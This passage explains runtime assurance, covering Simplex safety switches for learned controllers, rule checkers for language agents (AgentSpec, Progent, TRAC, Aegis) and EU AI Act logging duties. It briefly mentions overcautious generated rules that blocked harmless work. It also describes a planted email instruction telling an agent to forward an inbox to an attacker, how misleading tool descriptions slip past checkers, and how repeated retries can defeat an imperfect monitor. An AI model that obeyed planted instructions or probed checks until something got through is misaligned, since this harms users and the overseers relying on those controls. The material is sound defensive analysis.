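While the baseline controller drives, the neural network keeps proposing commands that nobody carries out. The system simulates their effects and trains the network on the results, with a large penalty for unrecoverable commands. The rover switched to its baseline controller in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the baseline controller from 1,000 starting points:

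| Result | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 runs | 8 runs |
| Reached the target | 865 runs | 970 runs |
| Ran out of time | 35 runs | 22 runs |

Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates came from situations the rover had got into. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the figures don't measure how well the retrained network would do on a new course.

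A separate test on a simulated pendulum shows a danger of training behind a safety switch. In one version, the system replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one and trained the network only on the replacement. Without the switch, that network proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. A network penalized for its own bad commands never did. If training never exposes a network to the consequences of its mistakes, the network may come to depend on the switch to catch them.

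In *Dynamic Simplex* (2023), Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues put more effort into deciding when to return control. Their planner simulates possible futures, including changes in weather, traffic and sensor faults, and penalizes repeated switching. In a driving simulator without sensor failures, it handed control back an average of 0.7 to 3.0 times per run, depending on the track, compared with 1.5 to 4.7 times for a version that looked only one step ahead. The planner has time to run its simulations because the safety controller is already driving the car.

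But the switch *to* the safety controller gives a weaker guarantee than classic Simplex. It uses a neural network to predict each controller's speed and chance of a collision, then weighs one against the other, so a large enough gain in speed could outweigh a higher chance of a collision. Luo and colleagues say that real systems should add formally verified conditions for this switch.

The safety controller was not verified either. It failed to finish any of its 30 runs driving alone on one of the four tracks. A one-way Simplex design also failed all 30, while the dynamic version finished every time. Returning control helped partly because the safety controller couldn't handle that track.

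### Deriving the switch from a barrier certificate

The braking example has a simple formula for recoverable states, but a power grid does not. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives the switching condition automatically from a *barrier certificate*. This is a function $h$ of the system's state that is positive in a region the baseline controller can keep safe and negative in unsafe states. Engineers prove that if $h$ starts positive, it never becomes negative under the baseline controller.

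For the braking vehicle, the gap $g$ minus the stopping distance works as such a function:

$$h=g-\frac{v^2}{2\times 5}$$

Under full braking, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so $h$ stays constant. A vehicle that starts braking while $h$ is positive therefore stops before the obstacle.

The next step is to predict $h$ at the next check if the advanced controller's command goes ahead. At 20 m/s and an acceleration of 2 m/s², $h$ falls at 28 metres per second, or 2.8 metres in 0.1 seconds. Because the vehicle speeds up during the step, this underestimates the fall by up to 0.014 metres. The advanced controller may therefore keep control only if $h$ is at least 2.814 metres. Adding the 40-metre stopping distance gives the same 42.8 metres as before.

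Damare and colleagues apply the same method to larger systems. If $\hat h(x,u)$ is the predicted value after one step and $\lambda(u)$ is the largest possible error in the prediction, the module switches when

$$\hat h(x,u)-\lambda(u)\le 0$$

It also switches when the system is so close to its operating limits that the error bound might not apply. Software does most of the difficult work in advance, so the module only has to do a quick calculation at runtime.

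They tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The module had to keep the solar panels' output voltage within 3% of its target. In one test, a deliberately bad controller kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched after an average of 127.4 time steps, and the voltage would have passed the limit after an average of 130.2. The switch therefore came about nine milliseconds before a violation, which is little earlier than necessary.

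The neural controller's speed gives an operator a reason to accept the extra machinery. With only the solar panels connected, it brought the voltage to its target in an average of 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the baseline controller. It never triggered a switch in the 100 runs of that comparison. Damare and colleagues report that the switch also kept the microgrid safe when they attacked the neural controller with misleading inputs.

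### Checking a backup plan instead of a backup controller

Engineers often have a backup controller that works well but is too complex to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents an architecture that lets them use it anyway by checking its plans one at a time. CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment.

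The advanced controller proposes a command. The baseline controller turns it into a plan that starts with that command and ends in a state where staying safe is easy, such as being parked at the roadside. The decision module then simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout and indefinitely afterwards, the module stores it and carries out the plan's first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

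If the system starts with a checked plan, it always has one in reserve, so both controllers can be wrong without making the system unsafe. A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but useless. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if three conditions hold: its commands are recoverable, the baseline controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

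In one simulation, 12 robots moved across a circle towards each other. The module rejected a new plan ten times and used the stored one each time. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7.

The researchers also simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The baseline controller used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft, adapted for larger groups. The table shows how close the aircraft came to each other with the networks alone and with Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep them at least 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) apart.

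| Aircraft | Neural networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Two aircraft collided | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but made the aircraft take long detours. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their intended routes, so its check made the system less cautious.

The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If a plan covered one minute of flight, checking 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but this system chose new commands every two seconds. It would need faster or parallel computers to keep up. Missing the deadline would not cause a collision, because the stored plan would take over, but the system would switch away from the advanced controller more often.

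Aviation also has a standard practice, ASTM F3269, for runtime assurance of aircraft systems with complex functions. The F-16 results don't show that Black-Box Simplex is ready for real aircraft. The module checked all the aircraft together, so in practice they would have to share their positions and plans reliably.

### The price of caution

A trusted switch can prevent every accident by almost never letting the advanced controller drive. *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, by Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, describes a near example, a one-tenth-scale race car. A module calculated everywhere the car might go in the next second and switched to a backup controller if that area touched a wall or obstacle. The car had no collisions in 80 runs on real hardware, but the learned controllers drove only 9% to 26% of the time on average, so the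 safety record mostly reflects the backup's driving.

Most of the track was less than a metre wide, so the car was nearly always close to a wall. The module also assumed that the steering would stay fixed for the whole second, although the controller chose a new angle 20 times a second. On a wider simulated track without obstacles, one learned controller was in control 99% of the time when the car ran at low speed.

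Better calculations can reduce the caution, as the microgrid switch shows, and so can a more capable baseline controller. If the vehicle in the braking example could also steer around the obstacle, it could recover from a smaller gap. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses several baseline controllers for a delivery robot. The advanced controller may continue as long as at least one baseline controller could bring the robot back to its path without letting it stray more than a metre away.

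Before deployment, software works out the recoverable states for each range of path curvature. At runtime, the module checks the path ahead and requires the robot to be recoverable only for the curvatures it might meet during a recovery, so on a straight path the robot doesn't have to drive as if a sharp bend were coming. Each decision took the module 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

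Engineers can also reduce caution by shrinking the safety margins, but this can make safety depend on the advanced controller again. Nesti and colleagues built a rover that slowed down as it approached an obstacle and stopped if it got too close. They tested the front margins at close to the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s. They kept the side margins smaller because wider ones would have caused many needless stops in a two-metre corridor. They justified this partly by assuming that the neural network never commanded more than 1 m/s, but a faulty or hacked network could command a higher speed.

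### When the model is wrong

If the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, a module designed for 5 m/s² will switch too late. In the worst case, the vehicle will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The proof is still valid, but only for a vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s² or more.

Musau and colleagues saw something similar in simulation, where their car had to avoid six traffic cones. It crashed in 93 of 1,440 runs (6.5%), and 53 of those crashes happened at the highest speed with controllers trained to imitate another driver. The simulator's friction differed from the real car's, so the car needed more than a second's warning. Extending the module's look-ahead eliminated those 53 crashes.

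The design also had a flaw that a better friction model would not have fixed. The module checked whether the current command would lead to a collision within a second, but not whether the backup could prevent one afterwards. Nobody had verified the backup either, so the car could enter a state in which a crash was unavoidable. Musau and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim a guarantee for the whole system.

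Engineers can allow for an uncertain model by planning for a range of conditions. Assuming a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² would protect the vehicle on a wet road, but on a dry one the module would intervene at 53.0 metres instead of 42.8. It is therefore hard to reduce both model errors and excessive caution without better measurements. Damare and colleagues compared their equations with the more detailed grid simulator and found that the voltages differed by at most 0.08% in the set-up they used to test the switch. The module switched 0.46% below the limit, so an error of that size was unlikely to matter.

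Handling uncertainty can be fast. In Mehmood and colleagues' simulation of seven robots with measurement errors or outside disturbances, calculating all the positions the robots might reach took about two milliseconds on a laptop.

### Faults in the switch itself

The decision module is usually defended as small enough to verify, which is truer of some versions than others. Mehmood, Bak and colleagues say in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* that Black-Box Simplex makes the module more complex. It has to simulate the whole system correctly, while a classic module may only have to evaluate a formula. Engineers no longer have to verify the baseline controller, but they have more code to verify in the switch.

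Even a correct decision module can fail if it shares a computer with a faulty advanced controller, which could crash the machine or use up its processing time. Nesti and colleagues separate the two with a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into virtual machines. One of their two virtual machines runs the neural network on ordinary Linux, while the other runs the decision module and the baseline controller and has sole access to the motors. Three of the seven researchers have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.

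They tested this design on real equipment, starting with a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. When somebody pushed the pendulum, the neural network began to lose control, and the module switched to the baseline controller, which steadied the pendulum. The two main steps of the switching decision together took less than four microseconds of the four milliseconds between commands. The neural network's output took up to 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, barely in time. The module also watched for late outputs, so a slow network would have triggered a switch too.

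When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the second system, the rover, the module ordered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. They then simulated an attacker who doubled the neural network's speed commands. The module limited the rover's speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the researchers describe only one course and one kind of simulated attack.

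The pendulum's module checked whether the current state was recoverable but skipped the switching rule's other check, whether the next command would lead to a recoverable state. Nesti and colleagues say the guarantee requires that second check, but they omitted it because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable states was so cautious that a single step was unlikely to matter. The pendulum never became unrecoverable in their experiments. In the braking example, the same shortcut would let the module wait until the gap was 40 metres, and the vehicle might then hit the obstacle.

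An outsider could find this kind of fault from a log of the sensor readings, the proposed commands and the module's decisions. They could use the system's model to recalculate whether each command should have gone ahead. They would not need access to the neural network or the replays that a model router's auditor needs.

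## Rules checked between an agent's choice and its action

A small program can also check a language agent's completed tool call before it takes effect. The program compares the call with written rules, then runs it, blocks it or asks a person. Such checkers work well for payments and file deletions, because a program can test the relevant facts. Unlike Simplex, however, they usually lack a baseline that engineers have proved safe.

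### Following a payment through one rule

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions that must all be true for it to apply) and an enforcement action. One example rule keeps an agent from sending money to the wrong person named Bob by requiring the user to confirm, before any transfer, a recipient who is not a verified family member.

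The insurance company could write a similar rule: "Before the assistant pays a claim, if the receiving account is not the one on the customer's policy, ask a claims handler." Suppose the assistant proposes to pay $2,400 into an account ending in 0417.

1. AgentSpec intercepts the call before it runs. The name of the payment tool matches the trigger.
2. A short function looks up the policy and finds an account ending in 8832. The accounts differ, so the condition is true.
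3. AgentSpec pauses the assistant and shows the handler the proposed payment.
4. If the handler approves, the payment goes ahead. Otherwise the assistant's task ends there.

If the accounts had matched, the payment would have gone through without anyone seeing it, even if the claim was false. The rule also depends on which tool the assistant selects. If somebody added a second payment tool under another name, the trigger wouldn't match it, so payments through it would go unchecked. Changing the candidate pool can therefore open a gap in the rules even if the rules themselves stay the same.

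AgentSpec's three other enforcement actions are to stop the agent, to run an action that the rule's author chose in advance, and to tell the language model which rule it was about to break so that it plans something else.

### What AgentSpec's rules caught

Wang, Poskitt and Sun first tested an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. They report that AgentSpec caught more than 90% of the unsafe code. In two categories, the agent's code never contained the requested flaw. In the other 23, the agent tried to run code 364 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts (91%). Of the 31 they missed, 22 were in one category, code that leaks secrets indirectly. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was unnecessary.

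In a simulated household, a robot agent without rules carried out 15% to 79% of the dangerous tasks in nine of ten categories. With the rules, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

People who knew the dangers in the tests wrote those rules. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code. In the robot tests, 96% of the tasks that o1's rules blocked were dangerous, but the rules missed 29% of the dangerous tasks. (One of the paper's tables gives 96% as the share of dangerous tasks caught, which doesn't fit that miss rate.) One generated rule protected only the configuration files named in its examples. Another banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, also warns that translating plain language into formal rules introduces errors.

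Testing a rule's conditions took less than three milliseconds on average, while the agents' runs took about 10 to 25 seconds. That average doesn't include time spent waiting for a person to answer or for a language model to reconsider.

### Permissions that shrink unless somebody approves

AgentSpec lets a call through unless a rule applies to it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead blocks every call that no rule allows, so a new payment tool would stay blocked until somebody permitted it.

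Nobody could write a list of permitted calls by hand for every request, so a language model writes one from the user's task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The jobs turn out to require reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes a longer list of permitted calls. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Both the legitimate jobs and the attack reach the agent through the text of an email.

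Progent separates the two by treating additions differently from removals. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only when

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks this condition. Any policy that would allow a new call needs approval. The planted email may fool the model that writes the policies, but it can't add the forwarding tool unless the approver approves it.

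Progent reduced the attacks' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Both results come from a setting that approved every addition automatically, so the solver's guarantee did not contribute to them. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before reading any hostile text. That policy alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every addition, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were additions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

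*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version of Progent because hostile text in a tool's results could cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver fixes this only if the approver recognises a bad addition.

Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones. Shi, He and colleagues also exclude attacks that make an agent favour one permitted option over another. A seller who wins requests by praising a tool in its description would therefore get past Progent if the tool was permitted.

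### Rules about the order of events

A checker that looks at one call at a time can't enforce "do not pay a claim until a person has approved it", because it has to know what happened earlier. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In this notation $\Box p$ means that $p$ is true at every step from now on, $\Diamond p$ that it is true now or at some later step, and $p\,\mathcal{U}\,q$ that $p$ stays true until $q$ becomes true. The claims rule is

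$$\neg\,\text{paid}\;\;\mathcal{U}\;\;\text{approved}$$

The TRAC system has two main parts. A labeler reads each step of the agent's work and lists the relevant facts, such as "approved". A monitor then replaces the rule with whatever the rest of the log must still satisfy, a method called progression.

| Next event | What remains of the rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the claim | No payment until approval | Undecided |
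| A handler approves the claim | Nothing | Satisfied |
| The assistant pays before any approval | Nothing can satisfy it now | Violated |

The wording of a rule determines whether a monitor can ever report a violation. One of the paper's examples requires the company to pay every valid invoice eventually, written $\Box(\text{invoice}\rightarrow\Diamond\,\text{paid})$. The company might still pay an unpaid invoice tomorrow, no matter how old it is, so the verdict stays undecided forever. The rule needs a deadline so that the monitor can report a violation when an invoice is still unpaid after that date.

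If the labeler never makes a mistake, TRAC's verdicts of "satisfied" and "violated" are always correct, but in practice the labeler may be a language model. Alamdari and colleagues compared this arrangement with language models that read the whole log and judged it themselves, in simulations of parcel deliveries, cooking and science experiments. TRAC with a small model as its labeler did better than the largest models acting as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges the correct facts for every step did not reliably help, so they were probably failing at reasoning about time. The comparison slightly favours TRAC, because the researchers used TRAC's own verdicts, produced with perfect labels, as the correct answers. A judge would have lost marks for reading an ambiguous English rule differently from its formal version.

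A test on artificial logs avoids most of that problem. The models had to decide whether event B followed event A at some point. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models coped with gaps of up to 1,000 steps but became less accurate when the rule was more complex. None of the models could use outside tools. A current model might do better by writing a short program to check the log, which the researchers suggest as future work.

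TRAC can also intervene before a violation. It has the agent's model generate several possible continuations, each three steps long in the tests, and counts how many break a rule. If the share passes a threshold, TRAC picks the best of five new outputs, reminds the model of the rule, or takes the next action from a "safer" model. For every combination of model and simulation, at least one of these methods reduced violations without much loss in performance. But the best method varied, so an operator would have to test all three. The continuations contain no outside responses, so TRAC may miss a violation that depends on what a tool returns.

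### Detection, enforcement and recovery

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that an auditor needs evidence from three periods. *Detection* means looking for weaknesses in the code before deployment, *enforcement* means checking and recording actions as they happen, and *recovery* means reconstructing events afterwards.

The evidence cited for detection is a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence class, and most of the projects come from academic research, so the total is weak evidence about commercial agents.

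Aegis enforces rules by allowing a tool call, blocking it or sending it to a person. In tests, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of calls. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. As with Fable 5's classifiers, false alarms add up in long tasks. At this rate, a task of 50 independent harmless calls has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm.

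Aegis also signs its records and links them so that later tampering is detectable. But even an untouched log can be useless if it lacks the right field. If it omits approvals, for example, nobody can use it to determine whether a payment had the approval it needed. In another of the paper's examples, a log records that an agent called an outside service but not that the agent had selected the skill behind the call at runtime, so an auditor would blame the agent and never look at the skill.

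Recovery is the weakest of the three. A method that hides statistical signals in each agent's writing let an auditor attribute 82% to 87% of the words and word fragments to the right agent. In a harder test with all identifying labels removed, accuracy was only 21% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. Knowing which agent wrote a passage also doesn't establish whether any agent broke a rule.

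Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and acknowledge that they have not yet carried out a complete audit on one system.

### Actions with a safe region

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* covers robots and other machines that use language models or similar systems, and its design still includes a verified safe controller. Papers on purely digital agents borrow less from Simplex. *ADMITBench* (2026), which tests AI advice for industrial plants, adopts Simplex's separation between the proposer and the checker but does not claim Simplex's guarantees. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such ideas to language agents an open question.

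For some digital actions, engineers can define a recoverable state, and a checker can test whether the system would still be in one after the action, much like the Simplex switch does. A checker could permit a file deletion only if a recent backup exists, because restoring the backup would undo the damage. It could permit a payment only through a queue that holds the money for a day.

The check has to cover everything that can affect the state a rule depends on. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. Suppose $60,000 has been spent, and each agent sees $40,000 left and spends $30,000. Either payment alone would stay within the budget, but together they exceed it by $20,000. The checker has to approve payments one at a time against a shared total.

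It also has to be able to tell the safe case from the unsafe one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit for two situations that require opposite decisions. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of allowing the wrong action, $\beta$ the chance of refusing the right one, and $\delta$ a measure from 0 to 1 of how different the situations look to the checker. Then

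$$\alpha+\beta+\delta\ge 1$$

If the records of the two Bobs look identical, $\delta$ is 0. A checker that refuses only 10% of the payments to the right Bob must then allow at least 90% of the payments to the wrong one. A stricter rule would block more payments to the wrong Bob only by also refusing more payments to the right one. An extra fact, such as a date of birth, can reduce both kinds of error.

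Some facts needed to check an agent's plan become available only after the agent has started work. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care robot that has to visit three rooms. A checker can compare the plan with the caregiver's instructions in advance, but it gets the information that one room is closed for a medical procedure only later, and it can check the robot's speed only while the robot is moving. The paper proposes a separate checker for each stage. If each of the three is right 99% of the time, the system is right at least 97% of the time. This bound is useful, but someone has to estimate the 99% from past runs, and the estimate may no longer hold when conditions change.

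### Answers without one

There is no comparable test for a misleading answer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot, a case that Alamdari and colleagues cite as a warning to companies. A rule about payments or deletions would not have applied, because the chatbot only wrote text. Progent does not cover such text, and Nian and colleagues audit only rules that a machine can decide. They give "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer" as an example of a rule that a machine cannot yet decide.

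A checker can partly enforce a rule against identifying customers, for instance by blocking any message that contains a policy number. But a town, a date and an unusual accident may identify the customer just as well, depending on what the reader already knows. Whether an answer misleads also depends on the reader, and people disagree about how much an honest answer has to mention. Engineers can't prove that an agent stays inside a safe region if people haven't agreed where that region ends.

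### Refusing, pausing and asking

When a checker blocks an action, the agent usually stops, which is safe only in some situations. If the insurance company's assistant has cancelled a customer's old policy and the checker then blocks the new one, the customer is uninsured. In AgentSpec's driving tests, a rule written by o1 made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, while the human-written rule adjusted the car's distances for following, yielding and overtaking. To prevent unsafe stops, the checker would have to confirm before a task begins that stopping will be safe after each step. None of these rule systems does this in general.

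Asking a person has a different weakness, which is that the person may approve a dangerous action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a study with 1,053 paid testers and put a dangerous command in each session. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Progent's rare requests may get more attention than a prompt before every command. But a person can also answer too late, for example when a customer needs money for a hotel on the night of a storm.

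The model a system switches to isn't a verified baseline either. In Alamdari and colleagues' experiment, the "safer" model was the same language model, told to follow the rules and given no task. The weaker models that answer suspected hacking requests in place of Fable 5 or Codex's usual model are no better verified.

### A checker that is itself a language model

In August 2026 Anthropic made a language model the default checker in Claude Code on most paid plans. The model can consider the user's request and the context, which fixed rules often can't. In Anthropic's study it caught 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. Anthropic was testing its own product, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. At the launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the checker might still allow risky actions when the user's intent was unclear, and might block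 harmless ones.

If a checker makes random mistakes, an agent that keeps trying is more likely to get a bad action through. Wan and colleagues calculate that if the checker wrongly allows 5% of bad actions, an agent that proposes ten different ones has a 40% chance of getting at least one through, and one that proposes 50 has a 92% chance. This assumes the mistakes are independent. The agent needn't be hostile, since agents routinely try something else after a refusal. Progent's standard message to a blocked agent suggests trying other tools or inputs. Claude Code limits the problem by asking the user after repeated blocks, but users approve 97% of requests.

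Wan and colleagues show how to get a guarantee that holds whatever the agent proposes. The checker must certify the whole set of permitted actions before it sees the proposal, the agent must have no way around the checker, and the fallback must be safe. If the chance that the set contains a bad action is at most $\alpha_t$ at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the remaining risk in the fallback and the rest of the safety case, then

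$$P(\text{violation})\le\sum_t \alpha_t+\eta$$

Progent's list of permitted calls has nearly the right form, but a language model writes the list, so $\alpha_t$ is unknown. Even if $\alpha_t$ were 0.1%, the bound for a 100-step task would be 10% plus $\eta$. One way of installing Progent also leaves the agent's built-in tools unchecked.

A second language model could check the first, but someone would then have to check the second. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which compares its gate for changes to cloud systems with Simplex, acknowledges that its assurance remains probabilistic and depends on calibration. Calibration requires cases with known answers. The insurance company could regularly put harmless imitations of forbidden payments into a test copy of its system and count how many the checker allows, repeating the count whenever the provider changes the model. For the rule about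 bank accounts, it can do better by recomputing every past decision from the logged call and the account on file at the time.

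## What the EU AI Act requires to be recorded

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to hire people, to keep automatic logs. These logs could show a regulator which model, tool or skill handled a case, but the Act doesn't explicitly require them to name it. For hiring systems, the company that sells the system also carries out the official check before sale.

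### Who checks a hiring system, and from when

No company has to meet the high-risk duties yet. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected as reasons for changing the Act.

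Suppose the insurance company's European branch buys a hiring system that ranks job applications. The software firm that sells the system under its own name is the *provider*, and the insurer is the *deployer*. A router from a third company sends simple applications to a cheap model and difficult ones to a stronger model.

The EU AI Act requires the provider to test the whole system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. The provider then assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. So the provider is the first to check the router, and an authority may ask for evidence later.

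### Logging

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. That list includes the time of use and the database searched, but not the model used.

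Whether the hiring system must log which model ranked an applicant is therefore a matter of interpretation. If the cheap model makes more mistakes, the choice of model is relevant to risk, which is a good argument for logging it. A provider could reply that the router is an internal detail and that logging the input, the output and the system's version is enough.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) classifies common gaps in companies' compliance with the Act. It counts a log as deficient if it lacks fields such as the system's identity, the time, the input and the output, or if nobody can link it to the system version that ran. The list is also an interpretation of the Act, and it doesn't include the selected model. A version number might not identify the model either. Microsoft, for example, changed the pool of models behind its Foundry router without changing the version.

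Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control. If the router company holds the only record of the selection, these duties may not cover that record. An authority can demand logs from the provider, but only those under the provider's control.

### Human oversight and robustness

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, override its output and stop it safely. A recruiter can override a ranking without knowing which model produced it. But if the two models have different weaknesses, the recruiter can hardly understand the system's limits without knowing which one was used. This is a reasonable reading of Article 14, though the text does not mention component choices.

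Article 15 applies more directly to attacks on a selector. It requires systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to change their output or performance. An applicant who hid text in a CV to make the router choose the stronger model would probably fit that description. A seller who praises a tool in its marketplace description is a less clear case, because the marketplace authorised the seller to write that description.

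Article 15 also allows providers to make systems robust through backup plans. A fallback model could be such a plan, but the article does not require the provider to prove that the fallback is safe, whereas engineers do prove this for the baseline controller in Simplex.

### Suppliers of models, tools and skills

Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and any company that supplies a component of a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus, as published by the European Union, added AI models to the list of components and made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

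This rule is easy to apply to a router service, whose contract could require a record of every choice. It is harder to apply when an agent finds tools on an open marketplace, because the provider can't sign an agreement with a seller the agent has only just found. The provider could restrict the agent to suppliers with agreements, although Article 25 does not expressly require this. Article 25 also exempts publicly available tools and components under free and open-source licences, other than general-purpose AI models. A free skill like those on the marketplace that AIR used could fall under this exemption, even though strangers wrote it.

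The insurer becomes the provider if it puts its name on the hiring system or substantially modifies it. Adding its own CV-screening skill could make it the provider, if that counts as a substantial modification. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing.

### When a new model means a new assessment

A *substantial modification* is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. It requires a new assessment.

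Switching between two models that the provider has already assessed is probably not a modification, since the system is working as designed. Adding a third model is a change, but the definition appears to exclude it if the provider planned for it. The Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. "We may use newer models" is much weaker than a plan that names the tests each new model must pass. Article 43 expressly exempts changes determined in advance only for systems that continue to learn after sale. That could include a router retrained on live traffic, but the provider of a fixed router with a new model in its pool would have to rely on the general definition.

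The answer also affects systems already on the market. A hiring system sold before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly (public authorities have until August 2030 to comply). Providers of older systems therefore have a reason to describe every new model as a minor change.

Official guidance may settle some of this. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidelines on substantial modification and suppliers' responsibilities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons welcomed the draft's treatment of systems whose components jointly influence a decision.

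### One job application

On 3 March 2028, a former nurse applies to the insurer for a job as a claims handler. The router gives the application a difficulty score of 0.58, below the threshold of 0.60, so it sends the application to the cheap model, which ranks it 61st of 200. A recruiter interviews the top 20 and rejects the rest. In October the applicant complains to the regulator that the system misunderstood ten years of hospital work.

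The provider still has its technical documentation, which it must keep for ten years after putting the system on the market. That documentation may describe both models and the threshold. But the logs from March may be gone, because the six-month minimum ended in September. Without them, the regulator would know how the system was supposed to choose between the models but would have no record of which one it chose.

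Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, describes a similar case in which a payment scores 0.72, just below the 0.75 that would trigger a review, and later turns out to be fraudulent. Investigators have to ask whether the score was wrong or the threshold unsuitable, so they need both numbers and the context. Solozobov proposes recording six kinds of information: the context, the logic, the boundaries between systems, signs of quality, any human override, and the timing. Applied to the nurse's application, a selection record would need roughly this:

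| Entry | In this case | What the regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 4127, 3 March 2028, 10:42 | Which rules applied then |
| Selector | Router version, settings and threshold of 0.60 | Whether the provider had assessed this version |
| Candidate pool | Both models, their exact versions and whether they were available | Whether the stronger model could have been chosen |
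| Grounds | Difficulty score of 0.58 | Whether the router followed its rule |
| What ran | Model named in the response, and hashes of any skills and tool descriptions loaded | Whether the chosen components were the ones used |
| Approval | The approved list in force at 10:42 | Whether the choice was eligible |
| Input | A protected copy of the application and instructions | What the stronger model would have answered |
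| Outcome | Rank 61, the recruiter's name, what the recruiter saw and any override | Whether a person reviewed the ranking |

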